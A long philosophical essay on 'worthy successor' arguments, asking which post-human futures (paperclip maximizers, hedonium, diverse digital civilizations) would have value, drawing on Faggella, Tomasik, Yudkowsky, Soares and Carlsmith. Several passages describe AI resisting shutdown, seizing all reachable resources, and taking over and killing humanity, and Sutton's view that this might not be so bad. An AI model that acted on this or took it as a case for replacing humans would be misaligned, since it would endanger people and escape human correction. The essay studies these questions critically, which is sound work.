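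Entropy depends on how many arrangements of particles would look the same from the outside. Far more arrangements look like a cloud of gas than like a cat. If we leave gravity aside, entropy is highest when matter and heat have spread out evenly, leaving a thin gas at a single temperature in which nothing more happens. Some people who talk about entropy mean that it is good to produce it quickly, as living things do, but an exploding bomb produces it much faster than a person does.

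Negentropy is how far a thing's entropy is below its maximum. People like it because living things keep themselves orderly. But the most orderly universe would be a crystal at absolute zero, where matter is as still as it can be. Nobody could live or think there, because living and thinking require change.

Intelligence looks like a safer standard, but mainly because nobody has agreed on a formula for it. Sutton endorsed defining it as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Under that definition, the maximum would presumably be a universe in which all matter had been turned into computers. They could work out how to achieve any goal, but they wouldn't need to have a good one. A machine that wanted only more processors would score higher than one that wanted paperclips, and it is hard to see why anyone should prefer the processors if nothing in them feels or cares about anything.

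Someone who values complexity may answer that she wants the amounts found in brains and forests, not the maximum. That is reasonable, but it means that she uses something other than complexity to judge which amounts are good. A body temperature of 37 degrees Celsius is a sign of health, but a person at 60 degrees is not healthier. Similarly, complexity could be a useful sign of a worthwhile successor without being what makes it worthwhile. Leahy's complaint that Verdon could value nothing but growth relied on much the same distinction.

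The test can also mislead. A good future might look bizarre to us, so a strange maximum isn't enough to reject a proposal. The problem with the noise, the gas and the crystal is that they lack what made the proposals appealing. Someone who proposed complexity because she admired minds, for example, finds that its maximum contains no minds.

Well-being does better in this respect, since a universe with as much of it as possible would be full of joy. But the way to maximize it might be to copy one very happy creature as many times as the available matter allowed. Shiller grants that something of value would be lost if we used all the Earth's resources to make a maximal number of identical creatures, "no matter how good their lives." He thinks that whether the loss would be worth it depends on the details.

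He considers the objection that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. He replies that humans are all rather alike, and that designers could make artificial creatures differ much more. Humans have also destroyed a great deal of natural variety, and it may be unfair to create beings who are worse off just to add variety. He adds that if a species is valuable in itself, a token number of humans in small communities would preserve it.

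These replies are a better defense of artificial creatures than of the view that only well-being matters. If 1,000 kinds of happy creature are better than 1,000 copies of one kind, when all are equally happy, then variety also matters.

### Does potentia escape the test?

Faggella uses the word "potentia" for what he would like to see blossom into the universe. He told Koetsier that the idea comes from Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher. In Spinoza's *Ethics*, everything strives, as far as it can, to go on existing, and its potentia is its power to do so and to act.

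If a worthy successor is one with as much of this power as possible, a paperclip maximizer is an excellent candidate. It resists attempts to switch it off, spreads copies of itself so that no single accident can destroy it, and takes over every star it can reach. A maximizer that only makes paperclips might eventually dismantle itself to make the last few, but one that also has the goal of keeping its paperclips safe will need guards, repair crews and a defense against asteroids for as long as there is energy to run them.

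Faggella might mean a wider range of powers, including the power to feel, create and understand, which is closer to the richness he described to Koetsier. The paperclip maximizer would still have many of these powers, since it would need to understand physics, invent spacecraft and outwit opponents. It would have no use for the others, such as enjoying music. So the wider reading excludes the maximizer only if the powers it lacks are essential, and anyone who says they are has to name them. Experience is the obvious choice, but then a successor with little power could still be worthy.

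A defender of Faggella can give a third reading, in which potentia means that life keeps becoming more varied and intricate in a way that respects the individuals already part of it. On this reading, potentia isn't a quantity, so it can't be maximized. Some researchers who study groups of interacting AIs are similarly interested in open-endedness, a system's ability to keep producing new things instead of settling into one pattern.

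The defender can add that the question of worthy successors is about what sort of process should shape the future, and doesn't presuppose that machines will replace us. We might want that process to be democratic, decentralized, or open to revision, and we could take a long time to decide. If we refuse to ask, we may never work out what we would owe to AI systems that turned out to be sentient.

The paperclip maximizer clearly fails this version of the standard because it settles into one pattern and treats every individual as material for paperclips. Slightly changing its abilities or its product doesn't help, because any machine that turns people into raw material fails to respect them.

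This is the best answer to the test, but it isn't clear that the successor Faggella describes would pass either. He says that humanity will probably "attenuate," and compares us to goldfinches, which have no say in where we put our sewers. A process that respects individual humans would presumably give them more than a little charity that ends when the computer is needed for something else. A defender could reply that we can respect goldfinches without giving them a vote, but respect must at least mean letting them live, and Faggella isn't sure that a future intelligence would let humans live.

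### How easily could a machine maintain itself?

The "ability to survive" in Faggella's written definition is close to what the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called autopoiesis, a system's ability to keep producing and repairing itself. A living cell, for example, rebuilds its own parts and maintains the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.

In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that an ordinary kind of AI could meet this requirement. He was replying to people, such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who doubt that AI could be conscious because it isn't autopoietic. Schwitzgebel doesn't see why consciousness should need autopoiesis, but he also describes a robot that would have it.

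The robot runs on solar power and moves toward the light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its parts together, so it falls apart if its power runs out. When a section of its leg breaks, it orders a replacement, scans it to make sure it fits, and swaps it in. If one of its three processors fails, it runs on the other two until a replacement comes. It checks its plastic shell for cracks, replaces damaged pieces, and rejects fake parts that would ruin it.

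Schwitzgebel doesn't think getting parts by mail counts against the robot, because we also depend on things our bodies can't make, such as vitamins, and some of us order those online. If continual self-renewal matters, he suggests putting the robot in an acidic place, where it would have to keep coating its shell with lacquer. He even thinks there is a case that his desktop computer is already minimally autopoietic, since it draws power, checks itself for errors, repels viruses and sometimes gets him to install new hardware.

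A reader who had heard Seth speak suggested a possible reason to resist this. A cell's function is to maintain the kind of thing a cell is, while a robot would maintain a robot, so their functions differ. If consciousness depends on the cell's function, the robot doesn't have what we have. But the reader thought this would show only that the robot's consciousness would be very different from ours, and did not see why it should rule consciousness out.

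Self-maintenance is an easy requirement, and a paperclip maximizer would meet it even if nobody imposed it. A machine that broke down halfway through converting Mars would make fewer paperclips, so it would build repair shops. The finished heap of paperclips doesn't maintain itself, but a machine that guards the heap does. Requiring the successor to extend itself wouldn't exclude the maximizer either, since it would have to extend itself to reach the next planet.

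The requirement could even exclude a better successor. A community of kind and happy digital minds might never have had to repair anything because human engineers look after their computers. It would be odd to judge these minds less worthy than a factory that makes paperclips and its own spare parts.

There is still a practical reason to want successors who can look after themselves. If humans had died out and those digital minds couldn't fix a power station, their civilization would end the first time something important broke. But this ability would prolong a worthless future as well as a good one.

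### Asking for several things at once

A successionist can require several traits instead of relying on one quantity. She might want successors to be conscious, because otherwise nobody would enjoy the future. She might want many separate individuals rather than one vast mind, so that there could be friendship. She might also want them to care about art, science or philosophy for their own sake, because a life of endless identical pleasure seems too limited.

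The paperclip maximizer has none of these traits. It does science, but only to make paperclips. If we change the story to make it curious, it still lacks the others, so a list of requirements is harder to get around than a single one.

A civilization of millions of separate machines could study the universe for its own sake, disagree about it and check one another's work without any of them ever experiencing anything. It would meet every requirement on the list except consciousness. Whether it should pass depends on whether every trait is essential or some can make up for the lack of others, and the list has no rule for this.

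Adding the traits into one score turns the list back into a single quantity, and maximizing it can again give a lopsided result. Suppose a civilization can divide 100 units of resources between joy and variety, and its score is twice the joy plus the variety. The highest-scoring plan puts all 100 units into joy, which scores 200 and leaves no variety.

If we multiply joy by variety instead, the best plan is an even split of 50 units each, which scores 2,500. But a civilization that lacks either one scores zero, so a universe full of joyful creatures who are all alike scores the same as the paperclip universe, and hardly anyone thinks the two are equally bad.

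A conditional successionist could instead set a minimum for each trait, such as joy, variety and curiosity, without saying how to trade one for another. This suits her well, since she only has to decide which successors are acceptable and doesn't need a formula for the best possible universe. Her minimums would have to apply to the future as a whole, though. Otherwise the paperclip maximizer could satisfy them all in one village and use the other planets for paperclips, which Shiller's condition about resources would rule out.

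The table applies these standards to the paperclip maximizer, the unfeeling scientific civilization, and a varied sentient civilization, in which many different kinds of beings lead good lives and keep their own machines running. The verdicts depend on knowing what each successor is like, which might be very hard to find out in practice.

| Standard | Paperclip maximizer | Unfeeling scientific civilization | Varied sentient civilization |
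|---|---|---|---|
| Faggella's written definition, if moral value follows from ability | Accepts it | Accepts it, if it is more able than humanity | Accepts it, if it is more able than humanity |
| Faggella's written definition, if moral value is a separate requirement that depends on experience | Rejects it | Rejects it | Accepts it, if it surpasses humanity in ability and value |
| Potentia as the power to persist and expand | Accepts it, at least until it finishes | Accepts it, if it lasts and spreads | Accepts it, if it lasts and spreads |
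| Potentia as growing variety that respects individuals | Rejects it | Unclear, since it isn't obvious that beings who feel nothing can be wronged | Accepts it, if it also respects humans |
| Consciousness alone | Rejects it | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| Shiller's better lives | Rejects it | Rejects it, if a life has to include experiences to go well | Accepts it, if the lives are much better than ours and use resources more efficiently |
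| Complexity alone | Rejects identical paperclips, but can accept randomly bent ones | Accepts it, though random noise would score higher | Accepts it, though random noise would score higher |
| Self-maintenance alone | Accepts it while it repairs itself | Accepts it, if it repairs itself | Accepts it |
| Consciousness, individuality and curiosity, all essential | Rejects it | Rejects it | Accepts it, if its members are curious |

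## Does the verdict change if the paperclip maker is conscious or happy?

Several of the standards that conditional successionists propose exclude the paperclip universe because nothing in it feels anything. But the machine in the story could be conscious, use conscious workers, or make happy beings instead of paperclips. We can learn what a person wants from a successor by changing these details one at a time and seeing which change makes her stop calling the result a waste.

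In every version below, humans have already died out peacefully, so no version is bad because of a massacre.

### Three accounts of a good life

Philosophers usually give one of three answers to the question of what makes a life good for the person living it. Hedonists think that only pleasant experiences make a life better and only unpleasant ones make it worse. On a preference account, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, even if getting it doesn't make her feel better. On a list account, certain things are good for us even if we don't want them. The list usually includes knowledge, love, achievement and pleasure.

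A novelist dies believing that thousands of readers loved her last book, but her publisher sold six copies and her husband wrote all the fan mail. A hedonist sees nothing wrong with her last years, because she enjoyed them. On a preference account they went badly, because she wanted readers and not just the belief that she had some. On a list account they also went badly, because she achieved little and didn't know it. These last two accounts disagree about people who want odd things. A man who wants only to watch the same film every day, and does, has a good life on a preference account and a rather empty one on a list account.

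One answer to the question *What are the best arguments for an exclusively hedonistic view of value?* gives the example of someone who would turn down a blissful life because it came with a single pinprick. A hedonist could say that this person is wrong, because pleasure and suffering matter whatever people say they prefer.

To judge a universe, we also need a way to combine the values of the lives in it. In the table, we use the simplest method, which is to add them up.

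| Version of the story | Pleasant experience | Satisfied preferences | List of goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the universe feels or wants anything | Worthless | Worthless | Worthless, if goods have to belong to somebody |
| The machine wants paperclips and gets them, but feels nothing | Worthless | Good, if unfelt wants count | Nearly worthless, with at most some knowledge and achievement |
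| The machine is conscious, and nothing else is | Good if it enjoys itself, bad if it suffers | Good for the machine | Some knowledge and achievement, but no love |
| The machine uses vast numbers of sentient workers, some of whom suffer | Depends on the balance, and could be far worse than nothing | Depends on whether the workers get what they want | Depends on the workers' lives, which could include some of the goods |
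| Identical minds in bliss fill the universe | The best of the six | Good, if the minds want what they have | A great deal of pleasure and nothing else |
| A varied conscious civilization also makes paperclips | Good if its members are happy, but worse than uniform bliss | Good | The best of the six |

### A Disneyland with no children

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but with no being that is conscious or whose welfare matters. Slate Star Codex Abridged quotes the passage, which ends by calling this society "A Disneyland with no children."

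A universe like this could come about without a paperclip maximizer. According to Slate Star Codex Abridged, Bostrom worries that consciousness may not be the most productive way to get work done, in which case companies that did without it would outcompete those that didn't. *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) describes another of Bostrom's scenarios, in which people learn to hand over all their thinking to outside programs that aren't conscious. Someone might hand over her tax return, then her letters, then the choice of whom to marry. If the program does each job better than she does, stopping may never seem sensible to her.

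On all three accounts, the empty park is worthless. Its computers might store a proof of every theorem, but on most list accounts knowledge is good for the one who knows it, and nobody is there to know the theorems.

Some people will still prefer the park to a heap of paperclips, perhaps because they think beauty has value even if nobody ever sees it, like a waterfall on an uninhabited planet. That view is respectable, but it means they judge successors by something other than capability, since the machine that made the paperclips may be as capable as the machines that run the park.

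### Getting what it wants without feeling it

Suppose the machine really wants paperclips and gets them, but feels nothing. This universe could be physically identical to the standard paperclip universe. The difference is whether we count the machine's goal as a desire whose satisfaction can be good for the machine. A thermostat "aims" at 20 degrees, but hardly anyone thinks that reaching that temperature is good for the thermostat.

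*On the moral patiency of non sentient beings part 1* responds to an argument that implies the machine's goal is as imaginary as the thermostat's. According to this argument, nobody can say objectively what a physical system is computing, so with enough ingenuity you could interpret popcorn jumping in a pan as a mind under torture. The post replies that this is only one of many possible interpretations of the popcorn, whereas a paperclip maximizer that consumes star systems and outwits conscious opponents is steering the world in a very specific direction, so its goal can't just be something we have read into it.

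That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether anything can be good for the machine. A guided missile also has a real target, but hitting it isn't good for the missile.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) expect that some digital minds may be sentient or sapient, or may have other grounds for claiming moral status. Perhaps having lasting, sophisticated desires is one of those other grounds.

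In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a human with a similarly odd want, a man who earns his living by solving hard mathematical problems but takes pleasure only in counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Rawls's theory implies that counting grass is this man's good. Many readers can accept that, because he enjoys counting and harms nobody. If he counted grass all day without enjoying it, and felt no disappointment when he stopped, it would be much less clear that counting did him any good.

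Derek Parfit raised a different difficulty for preference accounts. In his example, you meet a seriously ill stranger and strongly want her to recover. She does, but you never meet her again or find out. It would be odd to say that her recovery made your life better, so many people who hold a preference account count only preferences about one's own life. On that view, a paperclip maker's preference about paperclips in another galaxy would mostly not count.

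If every want counts, adding them up causes problems. One machine that gets what it wants might matter as much as one contented person, or its satisfaction might count once for every paperclip, in which case it outweighs everyone who has ever lived. The machine could also make a trillion copies of itself, all wanting paperclips. The most efficient way to fill a universe with satisfied wants might be to build simple devices that each want 2 to be less than 3.

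Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to prevent suffering, has more sympathy for the paperclip maker than most people do. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, he suggests seeing it as an agent that, much like us, treats its project as the most important thing in the world and struggles against obstacles. If we had grown up with that sort of mind, he asks, wouldn't we plead with others to consider our goals? He also thinks it is chauvinistic to assume that an agent far more intelligent than we are isn't conscious in a way that matters.

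But he doesn't conclude that we should let such a machine take over. We have values of our own, and the machine wouldn't advance them. Someone who refused to care more about some values than others would usually have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

A person who welcomes this universe because the machine gets its wish isn't admiring the machine's abilities, since a much stupider machine with the same wish would be just as satisfied if somebody else made the paperclips for it.

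### One conscious machine

A conscious paperclip maker could still have a bad life. It might enjoy each new paperclip, or it might be constantly dissatisfied, since an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible never has enough until it runs out of matter. A hedonist would have to know which before judging the outcome.

The answer also depends on what pleasure is. Some philosophers think it is an attitude toward something, not one particular kind of feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sunbather who senses the warmth on his skin and also has an attitude of pleasure toward it. On this view, a conscious machine would be pleased if it were aware of the paperclips and took pleasure in them, even if it felt nothing like a warm glow.

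If the paperclip maker feels pleasure, the value a hedonist places on its universe depends on whether larger minds can feel more pleasure. If one machine can feel at most about as much as a very happy person, then by the hedonist's standard almost all the matter in the universe is wasted. If a mind the size of a planet can feel a trillion times as much, a hedonist may have to prefer it to everyone now alive. No one has tested whether such a mind is possible.

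Although the machine has nobody to love, it does surprisingly well on other parts of the list. It knows more physics than we ever will, and it has carried out the largest engineering project in history. Some people would call that project a great achievement because it was so difficult. Others think an achievement needs a worthwhile aim, and that converting a galaxy into paperclips is no more an achievement than digging a deep hole and filling it in again.

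### The workers

Tomasik doubts that a paperclip maximizer would leave the universe as empty as the usual story suggests. Setting up factories on many different planets would take general intelligence, and the machine would also need virtual scientists to study physics. He calls such processes "suffering subroutines", a phrase he coined in 2011 for computations that a system runs as a means to something else but that may matter morally because of what they feel.

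In Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), a character named Alice objects that sentience was useful to animals because they competed with one another, whereas all the parts of a single AI serve the same goal. Another character, Brian, replies with global workspace theory. According to this theory, many unconscious processes in the brain work on incoming information at the same time and compete for attention. The winner's result is broadcast to the whole brain, which learns from it and acts on it, and this broadcast is consciousness.

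A paperclip maximizer might organize itself in a similar way. To understand string theory, for example, it might set up many research teams, have them compete for computing power, and broadcast each discovery. Brian thinks such teams might be enough like agents to deserve our concern. Alice asks whether this means that news reports and stock exchanges, which also gather and broadcast information, are conscious, and he says he doesn't know.

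Reducing Suffering's *What are suffering subroutines* goes further and treats humans as one kind of subroutine among others. Like any subroutine, we take in information, compute, and produce an output. Tomasik sees only differences of degree between us and much simpler processes. But a doorbell also takes an input and produces an output, so the description is too broad to identify where suffering begins.

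Even if the workers are conscious, they needn't suffer, but Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, offer an evolutionary reason to worry that they might. Pain guides behavior in many animals, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. If it is also the most efficient way to control worker robots, a machine indifferent to suffering would have no reason to avoid it. Humans evolved empathy for reasons that may not apply to a machine with no equals. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) considers whether something could serve the function of pain without causing suffering, and then raises doubts about that possibility.

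We can easily misjudge the workers' feelings. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses digital copies of human minds that work all the time. He says we shouldn't judge their happiness by whether we would be happy working constantly and never seeing our families again. Tomasik expects robots would generally enjoy working as hard as possible. Animals evolved to dislike effort because it uses energy, but a designer could make a robot that wants to do exactly its job. He adds that an intelligent robot might still feel a kind of anguish when its work failed, even with its physical pain switched off.

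The dialogue also distinguishes "gradients of bliss" from "gradients of agony". To get a worker to choose the better of two ways to do a task, the machine could make the better way feel like +10 and the worse way like +5, or it could make them feel like −5 and −10. The better way feels 5 points better in both cases, so the worker will choose it and the paperclips come out the same. But the worker's life is always pleasant in the first case, while in the second even the better choice is painful.

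A kind designer would choose bliss over misery, but a paperclip maximizer would choose whichever took fewer resources and be indifferent if they took the same amount. Carl Shulman, who told Tomasik about the problem of subroutines in 2009, complained that the possibility of misery gives no general reason to expect a worse world, because there can be "smiling happy subroutines too". He prefers the term "sentient subroutines".

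The number of workers is uncertain as well. Tomasik suspects that once a factory is running, most of the work would be simple and mechanical, with few accidents, no hunger and no predators. He quotes Schneider's 2016 comparison of a superintelligence to an experienced driver who hardly has to think on a familiar road. The machine might keep a few intelligent supervisors and a few planets' worth of computers for research. Finished paperclips then need very little attention, whereas many things humans value, such as conversation, require minds to keep working.

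Tomasik tried scoring the suffering in different futures, using numbers that he says he made up. For a typical uncontrolled AI such as a paperclip maximizer, he gave:

- −20 for workers, virtual scientists and other internal processes;
- −80 for experiments and simulations carried out without anything like an anesthetic;
- −10 for strange projects that humans would consider crazy;
- −100 for the chance that it finds a way to make more universe, and so more suffering.

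That comes to −210. His scores for an AI inspired by human values add up to about −228. They include −60 for experiments, since humans have some empathy, but −100 for simulations that people might want for their own sake, such as video games in which players kill conscious monsters. He gave +50 for ways of reducing suffering that nobody has thought of yet.

He warns that the error bars are huge, so the difference of 18 is not meaningful. The scores also leave out happiness, which most people would want to weigh against the suffering. But they cast doubt on the usual assumption that a paperclip universe is at worst empty of experience. It could be much worse than that, and a pessimist who hoped for it because it would end all misery would then lose that reason for welcoming it.

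On the preference account, a universe of workers in constant pain could count as a success if every worker wants paperclips more than relief from pain and the heap keeps growing. Someone who finds this appalling doesn't believe that getting what you want is all that matters. The list account gives a more ordinary answer. A team of virtual physicists who like one another and enjoy their work would have knowledge, friendship and achievement, and so would have good lives until the machine no longer needed them.

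### Real happiness behind the faces

Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces are not conscious. But suppose Hibbard's machine had really understood happiness, and each tiny face belonged to a mind that always felt wonderful.

This outcome is called hedonium. EA Forum's *Hedonium* defines it as the arrangement of the universe's resources that is best at producing pleasant experience, and credits the term to a 2012 essay in which Shulman asked whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. The definition on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, adds that hedonium is uniform, has only limited consciousness, and is always in supreme bliss.

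If the aim is to maximize pleasure, the minds would all be alike, because running any but the most efficient kind of happy mind would produce less of it. Friendship would probably waste energy too, since each friend has to keep track of what the other is like, and the same energy might run a third mind that is happy alone. A mind that remembers its childhood also uses more energy than one that relives its best second over and over.

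An example with invented numbers shows how this can rank above a flourishing human future on a view that adds up pleasure. Suppose 1 trillion units of energy are available each year. A person needs 100 units a year and gets 5 units of pleasure from work, friends, music and so on, after subtracting any pain. A hedonium mind needs 1 unit of energy a year and gets 10 units of pleasure.

- The human future supports 10 billion people and produces 50 billion units of pleasure a year.
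- The hedonium future supports 1 trillion minds and produces 10 trillion units a year, which is 200 times as much.

Making the humans happier doesn't help much, because each of them would need 1,000 units of pleasure a year to match the hedonium, 100 times what a mind in supreme bliss gets. Even if each tiny mind felt only 0.1 units of pleasure, a fiftieth of what a person feels, the hedonium's total would be 100 billion, still twice the human figure. The hedonium's total is higher mostly because its minds take so few resources to run.

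People often complain that such a universe would be boring, but as with a machine that makes paperclips, we have to ask who would be bored, and these minds never are. Tomasik quotes a commenter called Hedonic Treader, who pointed out that people spend a lot of time and money on sex, which is also fairly repetitive.

A hedonist can add that we picture hedonium from the outside, as a gray paste, when what matters is how it feels from within. This is a good reply to anyone who claims the minds are badly off. But someone can agree that each mind is perfectly happy and still think a universe with nothing else in it is missing something.

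Someone who would accept humanity's replacement by hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, values pleasure and doesn't care about capability. Hedonium could be less intelligent than a mouse, yet she would choose it over a brilliant machine that felt nothing. So she can't be an unconditional successionist, even though she would accept a successor that most people would find revolting.

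Someone who rejects hedonium wants a successor to have more than pleasure. LessWrong's entry says critics use the case as evidence that our deepest values don't all come down to happiness. To find out what else the critic wants, we could make the minds different and give each a long, rich dream about making friends, discovering things and climbing difficult mountains. If that satisfies her, she cares about the variety of experience as well as its pleasantness. If she objects that the friends aren't real and nobody climbed the mountains, she wants something that experience alone can't provide. Robert Nozick's experience machine, a 1974 thought experiment about a device that could give you any experience you liked, tests for the same thing.

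The two sides might share the universe. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) describes a compromise that it calls inelegant in theory but effective in practice. Everything outside a future civilization's home becomes utilitronium, which can mean either hedonium or matter arranged to maximize whatever a utilitarian values, and the civilization survives as a tiny island of minds. With the invented numbers, setting aside 1 percent of the energy for people would keep 100 million of them alive and reduce the total pleasure by just under 1 percent.

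Shiller's condition about resources ruled out the sealed village among the paperclips. The people get no larger a share under this compromise, so whether it is acceptable depends entirely on how one values the paste outside.

A machine meant to create happy minds may create suffering ones instead. Tomasik describes an AI whose designers want it to simulate a vast number of human lives, but which leaves out details to save computing power. The imperfect people it creates might suffer from mental disorders or go mad in surroundings that don't suit them. He thinks this almost certainly wouldn't happen with a paperclip maximizer, because paperclips are nothing like people. The danger may be greatest when the designers get the AI's goals close to human values but lose control of it. So a conditional successionist who prefers smiley faces to paperclips because they at least resemble something we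 want should consider that an AI with goals close to ours could produce a worse outcome than one that makes paperclips.

### A civilization with a paperclip industry

In the last version, the successors are millions of kinds of conscious beings who have friends, argue about philosophy and write music. They also love paperclips, perhaps for religious reasons, and use a tenth of the matter they reach to make them.

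Hardly anyone who would accept an artificial successor at all would reject this one because of the paperclips. People who find the paperclip maximizer's goal silly may find this civilization's religion just as silly, but they can accept it as long as the civilization has other pursuits. A list theorist will probably like this universe best of the six. A hedonist will approve if the beings are happy, though she will consider both the concerts and the paperclips a waste of energy, since hedonium would have produced more pleasure than either.

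If the share that goes to paperclips rises to 99.9 percent, the remaining 0.1 percent of a galaxy of 100 billion stars is still the matter and energy of 100 million stars, and humanity has only ever had one. Two people who agree completely about what makes a life good can still disagree about this outcome. One may think it splendid compared with our own world, while the other thinks it a terrible waste compared with what the civilization could have done with the other 99.9 percent.

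A person who cares mainly about preventing suffering may be the hardest to satisfy. A paperclip can't suffer, but a lively civilization keeps running new minds for work, study and entertainment, and some of them may have dreadful lives. Before approving of these successors, she would want to know how they treat those minds, including any they use as video game characters.

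## How much like humans must an acceptable successor be?

Richard Sutton has asked people to imagine that AIs refuse to cooperate with us, take over and kill us all, and then to consider whether that would be so bad. He finds it arrogant to think that our form of life should be the one that lasts forever. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quote him on the book's website, in If Anyone Builds It's *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*

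People can be horrified by a paperclip universe without insisting on a future of human beings. Yudkowsky and Soares don't insist on one, but they think a successor would have to resemble us in some respects. Other critics of successionism disagree with them about which ones.

### One missing value

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that carry over human morality reliably and in detail. He thinks human values have many parts, and that losing even one of them could be enough to ruin everything. He gives examples of minds that have nearly all our values:

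- One lacks only our dislike of repetition, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
- Another wants to feel that it has made discoveries, found love and helped its friends, but doesn't care whether any of this happened.
- Another makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them.

His idea is similar to dialing a friend's phone number with one wrong digit, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent like them.

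In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith relays Katja Grace's objection to this claim, that these are rather special ways of being slightly different from us. If our successors lost the taste for salt, for example, the future would hardly be worse. Yudkowsky allows for this, since he says that several possible losses would be fatal, not that all would. But he has also made a broader claim, that if you started randomly changing an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI made from it would fall rapidly.

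The two claims imply very different requirements for a successor. If only some parts of our values are essential, we could try to identify those parts and make sure a successor has them. If almost any error is fatal, a successor would need to match our values nearly exactly, and we can't write those values down.

People who reject a future of paperclips also disagree about Yudkowsky's examples. A mind that replays its best experience forever is close to hedonium, which many hedonists would welcome. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with endless bliss, or with good experiences that have no contact with reality. Yudkowsky has shown that a future could lose everything he cares about through a single omission, but his examples won't persuade people who never cared about what was omitted.

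Yudkowsky also seems to ask for too much when he says that a worthwhile future must *inherit* its values from ours. In his story *Three Worlds Collide*, humans meet aliens who eat their own conscious children, and the humans decide to intervene by force. The children's lives matter to the humans, even though the aliens got none of their morality from us. Carlsmith jokes that Yudkowsky's claim also insults dolphins and bonobos. Yudkowsky could instead say that a successor needs certain values, wherever it gets them, and that inheriting them from us is the only way we can count on.

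On this view, an acceptable successor can have any sort of body, but it must share our most important values. The paperclip maximizer shares none of them, so it is easy to reject. A mind that repeats one wonderful experience is harder for conditional successionists to reject, because it meets any standard that requires only consciousness or happiness.

### Strange minds are welcome

Yudkowsky and Soares say they have cosmopolitan values, meaning they care about minds in general, including ones that run on transistors and want nothing we want. They would like humanity to build superintelligence someday, after learning to understand it much better, and they would hate to see civilization stuck forever with 21st-century morals. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares writes that he would count it as a win if the future were full of artificial or alien minds having fun in ways he struggled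 to understand.

Soares uses ice cream to explain what he wants from an AI. He prefers vanilla to chocolate and doesn't mind whether an AI agrees. But he also wants everybody to have ice cream that they enjoy, and aliens to have whatever satisfies aliens. He needs an AI to share this second wish before it takes charge of the future. An acceptable successor could therefore differ from him in all its tastes, as long as it cared about other minds getting what they like.

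Soares doesn't expect every conscious being to care about this. In one of his stories, humans meet the drones of an Ant Queen, who politely explain that they would love to kill everyone and lay eggs in the corpses, but offer to trade because the humans are too strong. The drones confirm that the queen is sentient, but reply "that's a you thing" when the humans ask whether all sentient beings naturally respect one another.

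Soares still wishes the queen well. She is a moral patient, but letting her run the universe would be foolish, just as a toddler's happiness matters a great deal but nobody would let him drive. Requiring only consciousness ignores this difference and would make the queen an acceptable successor.

In another of Soares's stories, some engineers are sure that a real AI would have complicated goals rather than a single silly one. Their AI then kills everybody and fills galaxies with vaguely human-shaped puppets. The puppets dance in exaggerated ways, and no two make the same sounds. The AI never had feelings and dismantled itself long ago, so the shows have no audience. Soares thinks that the shows, though very complex, are worth no more than paperclips.

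Yudkowsky and Soares welcome strange values but reject most of the goals an AI might have, because they think most possible minds wouldn't welcome strange values in return. With absolute power, such a mind would prevent any others from existing nearby. Yudkowsky and Soares can imagine that a diverse civilization might one day choose to create a few minds that care nothing for variety or sentience, with guardrails in place. So a paperclip maximizer could perhaps live in their future as long as it wasn't in control.

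Yudkowsky and Soares say they would love a galaxy of happy machines, though people who call them human chauvinists assume they would object to one. They say their disagreement with successionists is over whether an AI built in a hurry would produce it. This is a good answer to Lumpenspace, for example, who also sees no value in paperclips but is confident that no superintelligence would make them.

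Some disputes with successionists, such as the one over hedonium, are not about predictions, though. Cosmopolitans also disagree among themselves. The post *your terminal values are complex and not objective* points out that even people who like the idea of a grand bargain between everyone differ about who counts as "everyone" and how to settle conflicts. Suppose 10 billion people share a galaxy with a program that has made a trillion copies of itself. One vote per mind would give the people about 1 percent of the votes, while an equal say for each kind of mind would give them half, though both rules sound cosmopolitan.

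The same post notes that choosing such a bargain over paperclips doesn't reflect any universal standard. Soares agrees that cosmopolitan values are ours and that other minds aren't obliged to find them compelling. One of his engineers remarks that humans would seem fixated on a single goal to a machine that wanted only titanium cubes, because we would turn many galaxies into happy civilizations and never set one aside for cubes.

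### How close is close enough?

Carlsmith worries that the reasoning that makes AIs look dangerous also applies to other people. He starts with the best argument he has seen for the fragility of value, which uses an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful when people aim for it.

Two sets of values can agree about nearly every choice that people ordinarily face. But a very powerful agent can choose from a far larger range of possibilities, including arrangements of matter that nobody has ever seen. The two sets may disagree about these, and the option that scores highest on one might be no better on the other than a random arrangement of matter, which is almost always worthless. This happened to the designers of the smiley-face machine, whose recognizer worked well until the machine could make anything.

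Carlsmith argues that this happens with human morality too, using the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to subway lines that share a track across San Francisco and then split up. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. But taken far enough, utilitarianism might lead you to fill the universe with rats on heroin, and a religion might lead you to spend all your time singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

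Carlsmith uses "paperclips" broadly, to mean whatever a powerful agent would produce if its aims were slightly wrong and the result was effectively random. Whether something counts as paperclips in this sense depends on who is judging. Nearly everyone would call a universe of actual paperclips a waste, but a universe that one person considers ideal could seem just as worthless to someone else.

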